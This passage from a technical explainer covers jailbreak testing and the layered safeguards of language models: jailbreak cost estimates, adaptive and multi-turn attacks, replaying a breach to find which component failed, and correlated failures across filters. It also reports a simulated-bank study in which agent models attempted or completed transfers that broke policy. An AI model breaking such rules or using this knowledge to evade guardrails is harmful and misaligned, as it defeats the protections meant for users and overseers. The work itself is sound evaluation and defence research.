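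FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published with the results, accounts for this limit. Under version 1.0, no known or easily discovered jailbreak of the catalogued kinds should reliably produce usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. A system that fails has a weakness that other developers already know how to defend against, but one that passes may still be vulnerable to techniques outside the catalogue.

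The bound also depends on how the study graded answers. In a sample checked by people, its automated graders missed 23.6% of real breaches. If they missed that share throughout, a variant would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. Timm and colleagues say they may have undercounted jailbreaks, but do not think this affects the comparison between systems. They did not check whether the answers were accurate or how useful the answers would be to an attacker. Experts disagreed more about the technical requests on chemistry and explosives, some of which might have legitimate uses.

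### The price of finding a jailbreak

FAR.AI also measures robustness by the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak through random search, which is the total spent on testing a system divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. It reports $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These averages imply total spending of about $3,700 on Grok 4.5, for 63 jailbreaks, and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, for 18.

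An attacker may need only one jailbreak, so the appendix also estimates the cost of finding the first. It imagines an attacker who takes variants from the pool in random order, tries each on 8 requests, and tests it on more if at least half succeed. The attacker stops when a variant passes the longer test. The estimated cost is

cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (V / W) × D.

Here c is the average price of one attempt and s is the share of variants that pass the short test. The expression in square brackets is the average number of attempts per variant. If a tenth of variants passed the short test, the average would be 17.5, compared with 103 if every variant got the full test. That figure of 103 comes from a standard sample-size calculation. A test of that size has an 80% chance of accepting a variant that works 85% of the time and at most a 5% chance of accepting one that works 75% of the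 time.

V is the number of variants in the pool, and W is the number expected to pass both tests. With 1,000 variants and 50 expected to pass, V/W is 20, so the attacker would try about 20 variants to find one that passes.

The last factor, D, corrects for duplicates. Timm and colleagues measure the similarity of two variants as the number of building blocks they share divided by the number of distinct blocks in the two together, ignoring blocks that every variant has. For n equally successful variants, the effective number of separate successes is n² divided by the sum of every variant's similarity to every variant, including itself. D is n divided by that effective number, so it ranges from 1 when the variants have nothing in common to n when they are identical. Ten identical variants, for example, count as one success, which makes the estimated cost ten times higher.

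The correction assumes that a single large weakness is harder to find than many scattered ones. That makes sense for an attacker who has to think of techniques, but less so for one who draws from a ready-made pool. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated jailbreak attempts, gives the expected position of the first success in a random order as (M + 1)/(k + 1), where k of M attempts succeed. If ten of 1,000 variants work, the first success comes at about the 91st draw on average, however similar the ten are. D is therefore better understood as an allowance for attackers who do not have FAR.AI's pool. According to the study, its dollar figures assume access to its tools and are only a relative guide for anyone else.

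The corrected estimates range from $102 in chemistry to $206 in cyber for Grok 4.5, and from $307 in chemistry to $581 in cyber for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither system had a universal jailbreak in biology. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 for Grok in cyber, about a ninth of the corrected estimate. It also claims that a $58 attack extracted harmful information in every domain tested, which conflicts with the biology result.

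No attempts succeeded against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so W was zero, which would make the estimated cost infinite. The team instead used about 3, the largest expected number of successes compatible with finding none at 95% confidence. The resulting figure of more than $14,200 expresses the 0.3% bound as a cost. It is a minimum, and more failed attempts would raise it. The same figure appears for Grok and Gemini in biology, although the formula uses each system's own prices, so it cannot show which of these systems is hardest to break.

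FAR.AI says the gap between the strongest and weakest systems is more than a hundredfold. Dividing $14,200 by $58 gives about 245, but the two figures come from different calculations. In the corrected estimates, the gap between Grok and the two strongest systems is at least 139-fold in chemistry and 69-fold in cyber. Changing the assumptions changed the costs but not the order of the systems. For example, an attacker who skipped the short test would pay a median of $925 per domain for Grok instead of $164.

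Expert time is another way to measure the effort a jailbreak takes. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compares two models released six months apart. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took 40 times as long to find on one as on the other, though AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Measuring expert time accounts for skill, which a random search leaves out, but the result depends on who does the searching.

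### Probes that respond to the target

All of FAR.AI's probes were fixed, meaning that the team decided their content, including any follow-ups, before seeing the target's answers. An adaptive probe changes in response to the target, as when a person rewords a refused request or a program keeps the changes that bring it closer to success. Timm and colleagues left adaptive methods for later versions because searching separately against each system costs much more, but they expect these methods to be especially useful against the most robust systems.

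Fixed probes can make a system look much safer than it is. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) tested five small open models with fixed templates and with an adaptive attacker trained through reinforcement learning. GPT-OSS-20B looked safest under the fixed templates, which succeeded 12.2% of the time, but the adaptive attacker succeeded 94% of the time against it and between 88% and 100% against the other four. The paper's defensive training did not always close the gap. For one model, the success rate fell to 11.2% for fixed templates but only to 33% for the adaptive attacker.

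Adaptive attacks also succeed more often than fixed ones in tests of prompt injection. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive attack on each of several defences for one small model. The average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, reported adaptive success rates above 90% for most of 12 published defences. The original papers on most of the 12 had reported rates near zero.

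People and software can both search adaptively. A person can notice an unexpected weakness and change strategy, and human red-teamers succeeded in every scenario that Nasr and colleagues gave them. Software can make more attempts and repeat the search on another system. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. FAR.AI's study excluded this and other adaptive methods, so its zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol provide no evidence of whether the AISI method would work on those models.

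A successful adaptive attack proves that a weakness exists, but the attack success rate depends partly on how much effort went into the search. Each system also faces different probes, which makes comparisons harder. Fixed probes are better for comparing systems or checking the same system over time, but a low attack success rate on them doesn't prove that a system would withstand a determined attacker.

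### Probes that take several turns

A multi-turn probe spreads a harmful request over a conversation in which each message may look innocent. It tests whether the safeguards assess the conversation as a whole. *MultiBreak* compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks with the same harmful aims and found that the multi-turn attacks succeeded more often, especially those with more turns. However, all of its single-turn prompts came from one generator, so better single-turn prompts might have narrowed the gap.

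Whether multi-turn attacks succeed more often than single prompts depends on the model. Cisco, the networking company, tested 15 commercial models with about 30,000 single-turn prompts and nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks (Help Net Security, *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, 2026). The success rate rose from about 18% with single prompts to 73% in conversations for Gemini 3 Pro, and from low single digits to between 11% and 16% for Claude models. Amazon's three Nova models resisted attacks better in conversations, and one of them had the lowest multi-turn rate in the group, at about 8%. Cisco used different strategies for the two kinds of test, so the number of turns may explain only part of these differences, but a tester still cannot predict one result from the other.

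Multi-turn scores also depend on how much effort the attack is allowed. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five published methods on 159 harmful requests while controlling the number of turns, retries and strategies. The ranking of the methods changed substantially with these limits and with the choice of grader. Some methods lost much of their advantage when they could search less. Published success rates for two methods are therefore hard to compare unless both were tested under the same limits.

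The software that runs a test can change the result. *AJAR* (Dou and Yang, 2026) ran an existing multi-turn method on 200 requests in a different test harness and raised its success rate from 65.0% to 76.0%. Much of the gain came from the harness removing failed attempts from the conversation the target saw. An application that keeps the full history would not give an attacker that advantage.

Dou and Yang then gave the target simulated tools. One attack method's success rate rose from 51.0% to 56.0%, while two others fell from 91.0% to 78.0% and from 76.0% to 55.5%. They suggest that tool calls interrupt the gradual build-up that some attacks depend on. The study used only one small, older model, so the size of these effects may not carry over to current systems. Anyone testing an application that uses tools still needs to test it with those tools switched on.

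### Counting repeated attempts

Researchers write ASR@1 for the success rate with one attempt per request and ASR@N for the share of requests that succeed at least once in N attempts. If each attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability θ, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − θ)ᴺ.

ASR@1 alone is not enough to predict ASR@N. Suppose that ASR@1 is 5%. If every request has a 5% chance of success on each attempt, about 92% of requests will succeed at least once in 50 attempts. If instead one request in 20 always succeeds and the rest never do, ASR@50 will still be 5%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore treats θ, a request's chance of success on each attempt, as unknown and models success with a beta-binomial distribution, which allows θ to vary between requests.

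The attempts also have to differ from one another. *Depth, Not Breadth* points out that this variation must come from the probe or from randomness in the target or its defences. If a tester sends the same prompt to a system that always gives the same answer, 50 attempts contain no more information than one.

*The Great Pretender* (2026) measures how dependable an attack is by counting a request as broken only if all of its attempts succeed. If the success rate per attempt, θ, is 50%, five attempts have a 97% chance of producing at least one success but only a 3% chance of all succeeding. Testers should use the higher figure to assess the risk of a leak, because an attacker may need only one dangerous answer.

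The safety company Gray Swan uses the looser count for prompt injection, the share of cases in which an attacker succeeds within 15 attacks. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the rates ranged from 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia. These rates would probably be lower with only one attack per case.

Testers can also decide how many attempts to make based on the results so far. AISI's open-source tool optstop continues sampling where an estimate is still uncertain and stops where it is precise or stable enough. Testers should set the stopping rule in advance, because stopping as soon as the estimate looks good would bias the result.

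## Tracing a successful jailbreak to the part that failed

A success rate measures how often a system breaks, but the people repairing it need to know which part failed. To find out, a tester works backwards from one successful probe. With full access, the tester can save the logs, repeat the probe to see how reliably it works, and replay it with one component removed or replaced at a time. The tester then compares the results with what each component was supposed to do. This method explains a single breach, and testers can use pass rates across a whole probe set to see what each layer contributes in general.

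### Preserving the evidence

The conversation on the visitor's screen is an incomplete record because the application may change a message before the model receives it. The hardware chain's software might drop the oldest turns of a long conversation or insert a product page. The tester therefore needs the exact text that each component received and returned, along with the guardrail's score and threshold, any routing decision, and every tool call with its result.

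*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) groups the information investigators need into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. The activity logs include system prompts and the records of the software that connects the model to other components. The documentation includes a change log. If a probe works on Monday and fails on Tuesday, this log can show whether someone updated the classifier overnight. Each party may keep its own records, so the deployer may have to ask the host or the developer for classifier scores and the model's reasoning. The paper suggests that developers and deployers either include this information in incident reports or keep it for investigators who ask.

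Before replaying anything, a person should read the answer and confirm that it broke the constraint. *JailMeter* (2026) describes an automated grader whose steps also suit a human reader. The grader identifies the intent of the original question, summarises the details and steps in the answer, and decides whether that summary satisfies the intent. Without this check, a team may look for a fault that does not exist or miss a real one.

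Grader errors like those described earlier can also distort a count of refusals. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 19 models refuse research questions about protein design. In a follow-up test, one of its three automated graders applied the label "non-response" to 58.1% of the answers it judged, while the other two applied it to 17.3% and 10.5% of the same answers. When the team read the affected answers, they found long technical replies. Their original rules counted non-responses as refusals, which would have made compliant models look stricter than they were, so they excluded the label from the refusal count.

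### Repeating the probe

A breach that happens once in 50 attempts calls for a different investigation from one that happens nearly every time, and an investigator cannot tell them apart from a single transcript. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models of seven to twelve billion parameters, 20 times each at a range of temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received different verdicts (refusal, partial answer or compliance) in different runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the overall verdict 92.5% of the time.

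Some of this instability came from the grader. At temperature 0, where a model should always pick its most likely next word, between 5% and 12% of requests still received varying verdicts. Larsen traced at least 9 of one model's 81 changes at that setting to the grader alone, and suspects that small numerical differences in the hardware caused many of the others. None of the requests used a jailbreak. Copyright requests were by far the least stable, while all 15 requests about self-harm were stable, so clearly dangerous requests may vary less than the averages suggest.

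By contrast, Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026) conclude in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* that single runs are reliable enough. They repeated 309 combinations of request, technique and model ten times each and graded the answers on four levels, from full refusal to full compliance. The grades varied by no more than one level in 91.9% of cases, but were identical in only 48.9%. Their binary success rate counts only full compliance, so a case that varied by one level, between a nearly complete answer and full compliance, could still switch between failure and success.

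To find a system's usual verdict, Larsen recommends one run at temperature 0, three at a low temperature and more at higher ones. Comparing two versions takes more runs. Suppose the full system breaks 80% of the time and a modified version 5% of the time. A single replay of each would show a breach in the first and none in the second only 76% of the time (0.80 × 0.95). Twenty replays of each are enough to reveal a difference that large, but not a small one. If breaches fell from 16 out of 20 to 12, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 30% of the time.

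The replays should use the same sampling settings as the live application, since a lower temperature would make the results steadier but would mean testing a different system. Alternating between the original and the modified version also helps, so that if the host updates something halfway through, the change affects both.

### Changing one component at a time

The guardrail is usually the easiest component to isolate. The tester can leave it running but stop it from blocking, so that the logs record both what the model wrote and what the guardrail would have done. The tester can also run saved answers through the guardrail repeatedly without generating new ones. If there is an input classifier, it must also be stopped from blocking before the tester can study the later components, because a blocked probe never reaches them.

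To check the application's message handling, the tester sends the final processed text from the log directly to the model, then sends the visitor's original messages under the same system prompt. If the model refuses the original messages but answers the processed version, something in the processing changed its response.

A system prompt is harder to test by removal, because removing it also removes the assistant's role, tone and general instructions. Weidener and colleagues tested the effect of such changes by sending 36 of their prompts to five models with no system prompt and with three alternative ones. Across these four conditions, the refusal rates of the two Anthropic models varied by at most 6.7 percentage points overall, although one of them varied by 20 points on the benign prompts. The refusal rates of the three models from other developers varied by 26.7 to 86.7 points, mostly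 because of a system prompt that told the model to refuse when in doubt.

A replacement system prompt can cause a refusal by itself, so the tester should run the probe once with no system prompt and once with a short, neutral one that doesn't mention safety. If the breach stops in both runs, the tester should restore the original prompt and remove one sentence at a time to find the one responsible. As a further check, the tester can add the suspected sentence to the neutral prompt, which should bring the breach back.

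Replacing the model gives the least specific result because so much changes at once. If another model refuses under the same prompt and guardrail, the tester learns that the application can work safely, but not why the first model complied. The swap can also disable a guardrail that reads the model's activations, since it was trained on those of the original model.

### Six possible findings

The replays show what each component did. To decide whether a component failed, the tester compares this with the safeguard plan.

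| Finding | What happened | What the tester sees |
|---|---|---|
| Model failure | The model complied with a request that it was supposed to refuse | The breach continues under a neutral system prompt |
| Guardrail failure | A guardrail received content that it was supposed to block and passed it | The guardrail passes the saved text again when tested alone |
| Wrapper failure | The system prompt, message handling, routing or permissions undermined a safeguard or failed to enforce a rule | The breach largely stops when that part of the wrapper changes |
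| Joint failure | Components that work separately broke the constraint in combination | Each component passes its own test, but the combination fails |
| Specification gap | Every component did its job, but nobody had given any of them the job of stopping this | The plan has no entry for the content or the route it took |
| Grading error | The answer did not break the constraint | People who read the answer disagree with the grader |

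If two components failed independently in the same breach, the report should list both failures, with the more important one first. The label "joint failure" is more useful for breaches that depend on how the components interact. Suppose the chain's system prompt tells the assistant to refer to products by stock number, and the output classifier recognises dangerous recipes by product name. The stock numbers are harmless and the classifier works well on ordinary text, but together they let a recipe through. The chain could fix this by giving the classifier the product list or having the assistant use product names.

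A specification gap can look like a guardrail failure until someone checks the plan. Suppose the chain uses a model that discusses chemical hazards freely and relies on a classifier to check its chat replies, then later lets the assistant email a summary to the visitor. If a recipe goes out by email, the classifier never checked it because nobody had connected the classifier to outgoing email, and retraining the classifier would not fix that.

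All of these findings depend on an agreed definition of a breach. In the June 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5, people disagreed about whether merely overcoming a refusal counts as one.

### A system prompt that undoes a refusal

In an invented example, the chain's assistant gives a visitor a recipe for a toxic gas. The chain's plan relies on the model to refuse such requests and on an output classifier to block any recipe the model writes anyway. A tester replays the conversation 20 times on the full system and gets a harmful answer 16 times. In 20 more replays without the chain's system prompt, the tester gets one harmful answer. The classifier blocks none of the 40 answers. People who read them all agree on which ones contain a usable recipe.

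The difference is too large to attribute to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92% for the full system and from about 1% to 24% without the system prompt. If the prompt had no effect, at least 16 of the 17 harmful answers would come from the full system in only about one in 900,000 experiments.

The two series used the same model and classifier and differed only in the system prompt, which is part of the wrapper, so the wrapper is the main cause. In the shop's prompt, the tester finds a sentence copied from the employees' version of the assistant, saying that all users have completed chemical safety training. A neutral replacement prompt also stops the breach, and adding the copied sentence to it brings the breach back. This rules out the explanation that the probe simply made less sense without the shop's instructions.

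The classifier is a second cause. It cannot explain why the rate fell from 16 to 1, because it passed everything both times. But it was supposed to block recipes under the plan, and it missed all 17. The log contains a score for each of those answers, so the classifier did run and received the full text. Without those scores, the tester could not rule out a bug that had disconnected it, which would be another wrapper failure. Even after 17 misses in a row, the classifier could still catch up to about 16% of such answers, by the calculation used earlier for zero successes. All 17 also came from a single probe, so they are weak evidence of how it performs on other recipes.

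The one harmful answer without the system prompt suggests that the model itself may have a weakness, and that case needs more replays. The model may also be partly at fault for the other 16. A business can legitimately tell a model that its users are trained professionals, and many developers intend their models to take such statements into account. But if the developer had promised that no customer's instructions could make the model give this kind of recipe, the model belongs on the list too. Such promises can be realistic. In the tests by Weidener and colleagues, the two Anthropic models refused all the questions about dangerous pathogens and toxins in all four conditions, although filters outside the models may have been responsible.

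### Whether every breach is a joint failure

Calling a breach a joint failure of every layer gives nobody a reason to repair one component instead of another, because the description fits every breach in a layered system. Every layer did have to miss the breach. If the classifier had blocked the recipe, the visitor would not have received it, whatever the system prompt said. But that would be true even if the chain had never set up the classifier to look for recipes, and the same reasoning would count the login page as a failure for letting the visitor in.

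A narrower version of the objection is that the prompt and the classifier failed only because of each other. The tester can check this by giving the classifier the saved recipes without the system prompt or the rest of the conversation. If the classifier lets them through again, it fails on its own. In that case, the visitor's request exposed two separate failures, because the prompt leads the model to write recipes whether or not the classifier is running. If the classifier blocks the saved recipes when tested alone but let them through in the live application, the right finding is joint failure.

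The objection is more persuasive against ranking the causes. The wrapper ranks first if the question is why this application produces recipes when the same model and classifier rarely do under a different prompt. The classifier ranks first if the question is why recipes the model had already written reached visitors. Neither answer is wrong, and the replays alone cannot determine which question to ask.

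The chain's plan can settle which failure was the main one. This plan treats the model's refusal as the main defence and the classifier as a backup. The prompt disabled the refusal, so the model's failure is the main one. Under the arrangement described earlier, with a permissive model for employees and a classifier to protect the public, the classifier's misses would be the main failure even if the replay results were the same.

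### Attempted and completed actions

For an assistant that uses tools, the tester also has to separate what the model tried to do from what happened. A permission system may block a forbidden action, making the outcome look safe even though the model broke the rule. The final reply can also mislead, because a model may describe the rule correctly and still make the forbidden tool call.

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, tested this in a simulated bank. The bank's policy prohibited transfers above $1,000 and splitting a larger payment to get around the limit. They gave Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B ordinary payment requests, not jailbreaks, under three conditions. In the first, the model had no tools. In the second, it had tools but the software blocked prohibited transfers. In the third, the software recorded violations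 but let them go through.

Without tools, Llama never gave advice that broke the policy. With tools, on requests that required some arithmetic, it attempted a violation in 82% of cases when the software blocked violations, and completed one in 41% of cases when the software allowed them. On the plainest requests, it attempted or completed violations in 63% of cases. Mistral committed none on the plainest requests, but its violation rate rose to 57% on the arithmetic requests and 76% on requests that described the transfer as an internal adjustment.

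Yu and colleagues interpret the gap between 82% and 41% as the share of violations that enforcement stopped. Their design does not support this, because the 41% comes from the condition in which nothing was blocked. Some transfers may have failed for other reasons, or the model may have behaved differently in the two conditions. An example in the paper suggests that the model's behavior differed. Given the same request at temperature 0, it sent two transfers of $1,000 in one condition and tried a single transfer of $2,000 in the other. Blocking cannot explain this difference, because the model chose its approach before the software had anything to block.

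Attempts and completions could be compared if both were counted in the same runs. The log would record each prohibited call the model made, the permission system's decision, and any change in the account balance. The two published rates still show that a model can often attempt what it would refuse to recommend in conversation, at least in this one simulated task with two older open models.

When the software blocks a prohibited transfer, the permission system has worked, but the model has failed if the plan expected it to respect the limit. If the transfer goes through, the permission system has failed too, unless it was not configured to enforce the limit. In the third condition, the researchers had deliberately switched enforcement off, so the completed transfers are not evidence of a faulty permission system.

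The comparison with the first condition also needs care, because a model without tools cannot transfer money and its violation rate was therefore guaranteed to be zero. A better control would give the model a harmless tool, such as one that only writes to a log, to test whether merely having a tool makes it more likely to break the rule.

### What an outsider can observe

Outside testers can send probes and read the answers, but they usually cannot see the logs or switch off individual components. They may not know which components are present. For example, Google Cloud runs its own classifier to detect images of child sexual abuse in requests to the Anthropic models it hosts. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* explains that this classifier is separate from the filters that come with the models. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says that refusals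 on its Bedrock service come from several layers, including the model's training and the platform's own protections. Kien Do of TrendAI Research reports that a model with the same weights can resist a jailbreak on one host and fail on another because the hosts validate messages differently.

Some refusals reveal where they came from. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, distinguishes system refusals, which return an error or nothing, from model refusals, which are generated text. This distinction is a reasonable first guide, but an application can turn an error into a polite sentence, and a filter can return a prewritten refusal that reads as if the model wrote it.

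Weidener and colleagues had somewhat better evidence that a filter produced the refusals. In their system-prompt test, the API marked most of the Anthropic refusals as filtered content. In their main test, 99.8% of the 2,223 Anthropic refusals had the same reason code, which they consider typical of a policy filter with a few standard replies. The code is weaker evidence than the API's marker because automated graders assigned it after reading the answers. A model trained to refuse in standard phrases could have produced the same result.

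They therefore attribute the high refusal rate to Anthropic's "access path", meaning whatever combination of training and filtering a customer reaches through the API. They say that a more specific attribution would require tests that separate the parts. The same problem arises when an outsider replaces one model with another. Claude Opus 4.7 refused in 112 trials where Opus 4.6 had not, while the reverse happened once. The prompts were identical, but Anthropic may have changed its filters along with the weights, so the comparison cannot show which change made the newer system stricter.

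Errors and filter markers are even less useful for tracing a successful jailbreak. They appear only when something stops a request, so they can identify a component that worked, but a successful jailbreak produces an ordinary answer with no marker.

### The Four-Checkpoint study

Dhahbi and Thimmaraju try to locate failures from outside a system by choosing probes that should each defeat a particular defence. They divide the system's defences into four checkpoints. Two examine the request and two examine the answer, and in each pair one looks for harmful wording and the other for harmful purpose. They designed 13 evasion techniques, each aimed at one checkpoint, and applied them to 81 harmful requests. They then sent both the altered and original requests to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for a total of 3,312 single-message tests.

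Their four grades run from level 0, a full refusal, to level 3, full compliance. Level 1 is a refusal that still reveals some specific details, and level 2 is an answer that supplies most of what the request asked for. The binary success rate counts only level 3. The weighted attack success rate averages the grades instead:

WASR = (1/n) Σ wᵢ × 100%, where wᵢ = levelᵢ / 3.

The weights are therefore 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. The binary rate was 22.6% and the weighted rate 52.7%. The weighted rate measures average severity, so it does not mean that more than half of the attacks succeeded. Ten answers at level 1 add about as much to it as three or four at level 3, although ten vague hints may be of no use to anyone.

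Most of the gap between the two rates comes from level 2. The study's breakdown implies that about 42% of all answers were at that level and only about 7% at level 1. The binary rate is as low as 22.6% partly because the study defines success strictly. Many graders would count a level 2 answer, which supplies most of the requested information, as a breach, and the binary rate would then have been about 64%, higher than the weighted one.

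The weighted rate was about 12% for plain requests and 13% for techniques that target harmful wording in the request. It was 60% for techniques that target the request's purpose, and 72% to 79% for techniques that target the two output checkpoints. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju conclude that defences are weakest at the output stage and recommend strengthening output filters.

The design cannot establish this, because the researchers did not observe or remove any of the defences. They themselves call the four-checkpoint pipeline "a useful abstraction rather than a claim about internal architecture". If a system has no separate output filter, the output-stage probes measured something else. A technique's name indicates which defence its designers had in mind, but a successful probe shows only that the system as a whole let it through.

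The probes also overlap, since Dhahbi and Thimmaraju acknowledge that those aimed at the output stage also disguised the purpose of the request. Their higher success rate therefore reflects both changes. To test the output stage alone, a tester would need to bypass the input defences or send prepared answers directly to the output filter, and both require access to the system.

A simpler explanation fits the results equally well. The model's trained refusal may be the only defence that matters here, and it may weaken steadily as requests look less like those in its training data. The output-stage probes were the most heavily disguised, so they would then succeed most often even with no output filter. Sending the same probes to an open model with no guardrails would test this. If the same pattern appeared, it could not be evidence of weak output filters. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju leave testing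 open models to future work.

The grading adds another uncertainty. The automated grader received the category of harm but not the original request. When a technique changes the request in a probe, the answer may fit the new request without providing what the original one called for. *JailMeter*'s method of comparing the answer with the original intent would help catch such cases. The grader was also one of the three models under test, Claude Sonnet 4. Its labels matched manual labels on 91 of 100 answers, but that sample included only about seven answers for each of the 13 techniques and the plain requests, so an error confined to the output-stage techniques could have gone unnoticed.

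A developer can still use the results to decide where to start looking. Claude Sonnet 4's weighted rate was 51% for techniques aimed at the output's wording and 80% for those aimed at its purpose, while GPT-5's rates were 87% and 82%. A developer with access could take the successful probes from the worst group, check in the logs whether an output filter ran, and replay them with that filter isolated. Outside testers can help the developer find the right logs by reporting the exact time, host, model name and any request identifiers along with the transcript.

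## Measuring what each layer adds

Replaying a single breach shows which part failed that time. To decide whether a layer is worth having, a developer needs to run a whole set of probes and count the attacks it stops that the other layers would have let through. Testing each layer alone and multiplying the miss rates usually makes the system look safer than it is, because an attack that gets past one layer is often more likely than average to get past the next.

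### Two kinds of miss rate

A layer's standalone miss rate is the share of attacks that it fails to stop when tested alone. Its conditional miss rate is the share that it fails to stop among the attacks that reach it, which are those that every earlier layer has missed. For a system with three layers,

P(breach) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × P(M₃ | M₁ and M₂),

where Mᵢ means that layer i misses the attack and the vertical bar means "given that". The equation always holds for a fixed set of attacks, because each factor divides the number of attacks that leave a layer by the number that entered it. Standalone rates can replace the conditional ones only if the layers fail independently.

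In an invented example, testers send 1,000 attacks to a system with an input filter, a model trained to refuse, and an output filter.

| Layer | Attacks that reach it | Attacks it misses | Conditional miss rate | Standalone miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 10% |
| Model | 100 | 30 | 30% | 12% |
| Output filter | 30 | 6 | 20% | 10% |

Six of the 1,000 attacks succeed, or 0.6%, which is the product of the conditional rates. Multiplying the standalone rates instead gives 0.12%, or about one attack. To get the standalone rates, the testers switched off both filters and sent all 1,000 attacks to the model, which complied with 120. They then ran those 120 harmful answers through the output filter, which missed 12.

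The model's conditional miss rate is 2.5 times its standalone rate, and the output filter's is twice its standalone rate. Multiplying these ratios gives the fivefold gap. The model complied with 30 of the 100 attacks that the input filter passed and 90 of the 900 that it blocked, so it was three times as likely to comply with an attack that the filter missed. The model and the input filter may have been trained on similar examples, in which case an attack with a disguise missing from those examples could get past both.

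Even a weak correlation can have this effect. For two layers that see the same input and miss it with probabilities p₁ and p₂,

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. The input filter and the model would both miss 1.2% of attacks if they failed independently, but they actually miss 3%. That takes a correlation of only about 0.18. When both miss rates are low, their product is so small that a slight correlation can easily outweigh it.

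### First in or last out

Without filters, 120 of the 1,000 attacks succeed. Adding the input filter first cuts this to 30, so the filter appears to prevent 90 breaches. If the output filter is already in place, only 12 attacks succeed, and adding the input filter cuts them to 6. The input filter now prevents only 6 breaches, and removing it from the finished system would let those 6 attacks succeed again. Likewise, the output filter prevents 108 breaches when added first but 24 when added last. Together, the two filters prevent 114 in either order.

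Part of this drop would occur even if the layers were independent, since a later layer has fewer attacks left to stop. An independent input filter with a 10% miss rate would still have cut the 12 remaining breaches to about one. This filter misses half of the attacks that get past the model and the output filter, so it only cuts the breaches to six.

A developer choosing a first filter for an unprotected model needs the larger figure, and one deciding whether to drop a filter from a complete system needs the smaller one. Averaging over both orders of adding the filters would credit the input filter with stopping 48 breaches and the output filter with stopping 66, but those averages don't apply to either developer's decision.

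A guardrail can block many attacks and still add almost no protection. In their survey, Wang and colleagues sent 1,000 jailbreak prompts found in circulation to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and 7.8% succeeded. They then added GradSafe, a guardrail that looks for signs of a harmful request in the model's gradients (the changes that training on a given answer would make to its weights). GradSafe blocked about 40% of the prompts, but the success rate fell only to 7.7%. If it had blocked successful and unsuccessful attacks at the same rate, the success rate would have dropped to about 4.7%. The model would have resisted nearly all the blocked prompts anyway. By contrast, WildGuard, set up to check the same prompts, let 3.3% of them through and lowered the success rate to 0.4%.

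### Seven defences around one model

The usual argument for stacking defences is that different mechanisms fail on different attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested this in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* by measuring three quantities (estimands) that earlier work had tended to confuse with one another.

| Estimand | What the attacker does | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour-level co-vulnerability | Optimises a separate prompt against each defence | Whether the same harmful requests can get past both defences |
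| Prompt-level co-failure | Sends the same prompt to both defences | Whether both defences miss the same input |
| Assembled-stack residual | Optimises prompts against the whole pipeline | How often attacks on the deployed system succeed |

The invented example measures prompt-level co-failure, because every layer faces the same 1,000 attacks. Behaviour-level results cannot replace this measurement, because an attacker might get the same request past each of two defences with a different prompt, even though each defence would have caught the prompt that beat the other.

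Alotaibi and Ahmed added defences to Vicuna-7B, a small open model with weak refusals, and attacked it with 100 harmful requests. They chose a weak model because nobody can measure whether defences fail together if attacks rarely succeed. Their main attack was a genetic search that took account of the defence it faced. It recombined framing sentences and kept the combinations that brought the model closest to complying. They ran the search three times, for 300 attempts per defence, and measured false refusals on 100 harmless prompts matched to the harmful ones.

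| Defence | How it works | Attack success | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The model's own refusals only | 74% | 8% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | A system prompt encourages refusal | 75% | 39% |
| Early-layer linear probe | Classifies activations from an early layer of the model | 75% | 15% |
| Token-anomaly statistic | Blocks odd-looking text without using a model | 74% | 8% |
| Middle-layer linear probe | Classifies activations from a middle layer | 73% | 26% |
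| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that the model rates as improbable | 72% | 8% |
| Perturbation aggregator | Runs several altered copies of the prompt and follows the majority | 65% | 20% |
| Guard model | A separate classifier checks the request and the answer | 3% | 26% |

Only the guard model cut attack success substantially. The perturbation aggregator had a smaller effect that is unlikely to be due to chance, and the other five defences had no detectable effect. Each search against a defence started from prompts already optimised against the bare model, which gave it more chances to succeed, so the two rates of 75% do not mean that those defences helped the attacker.

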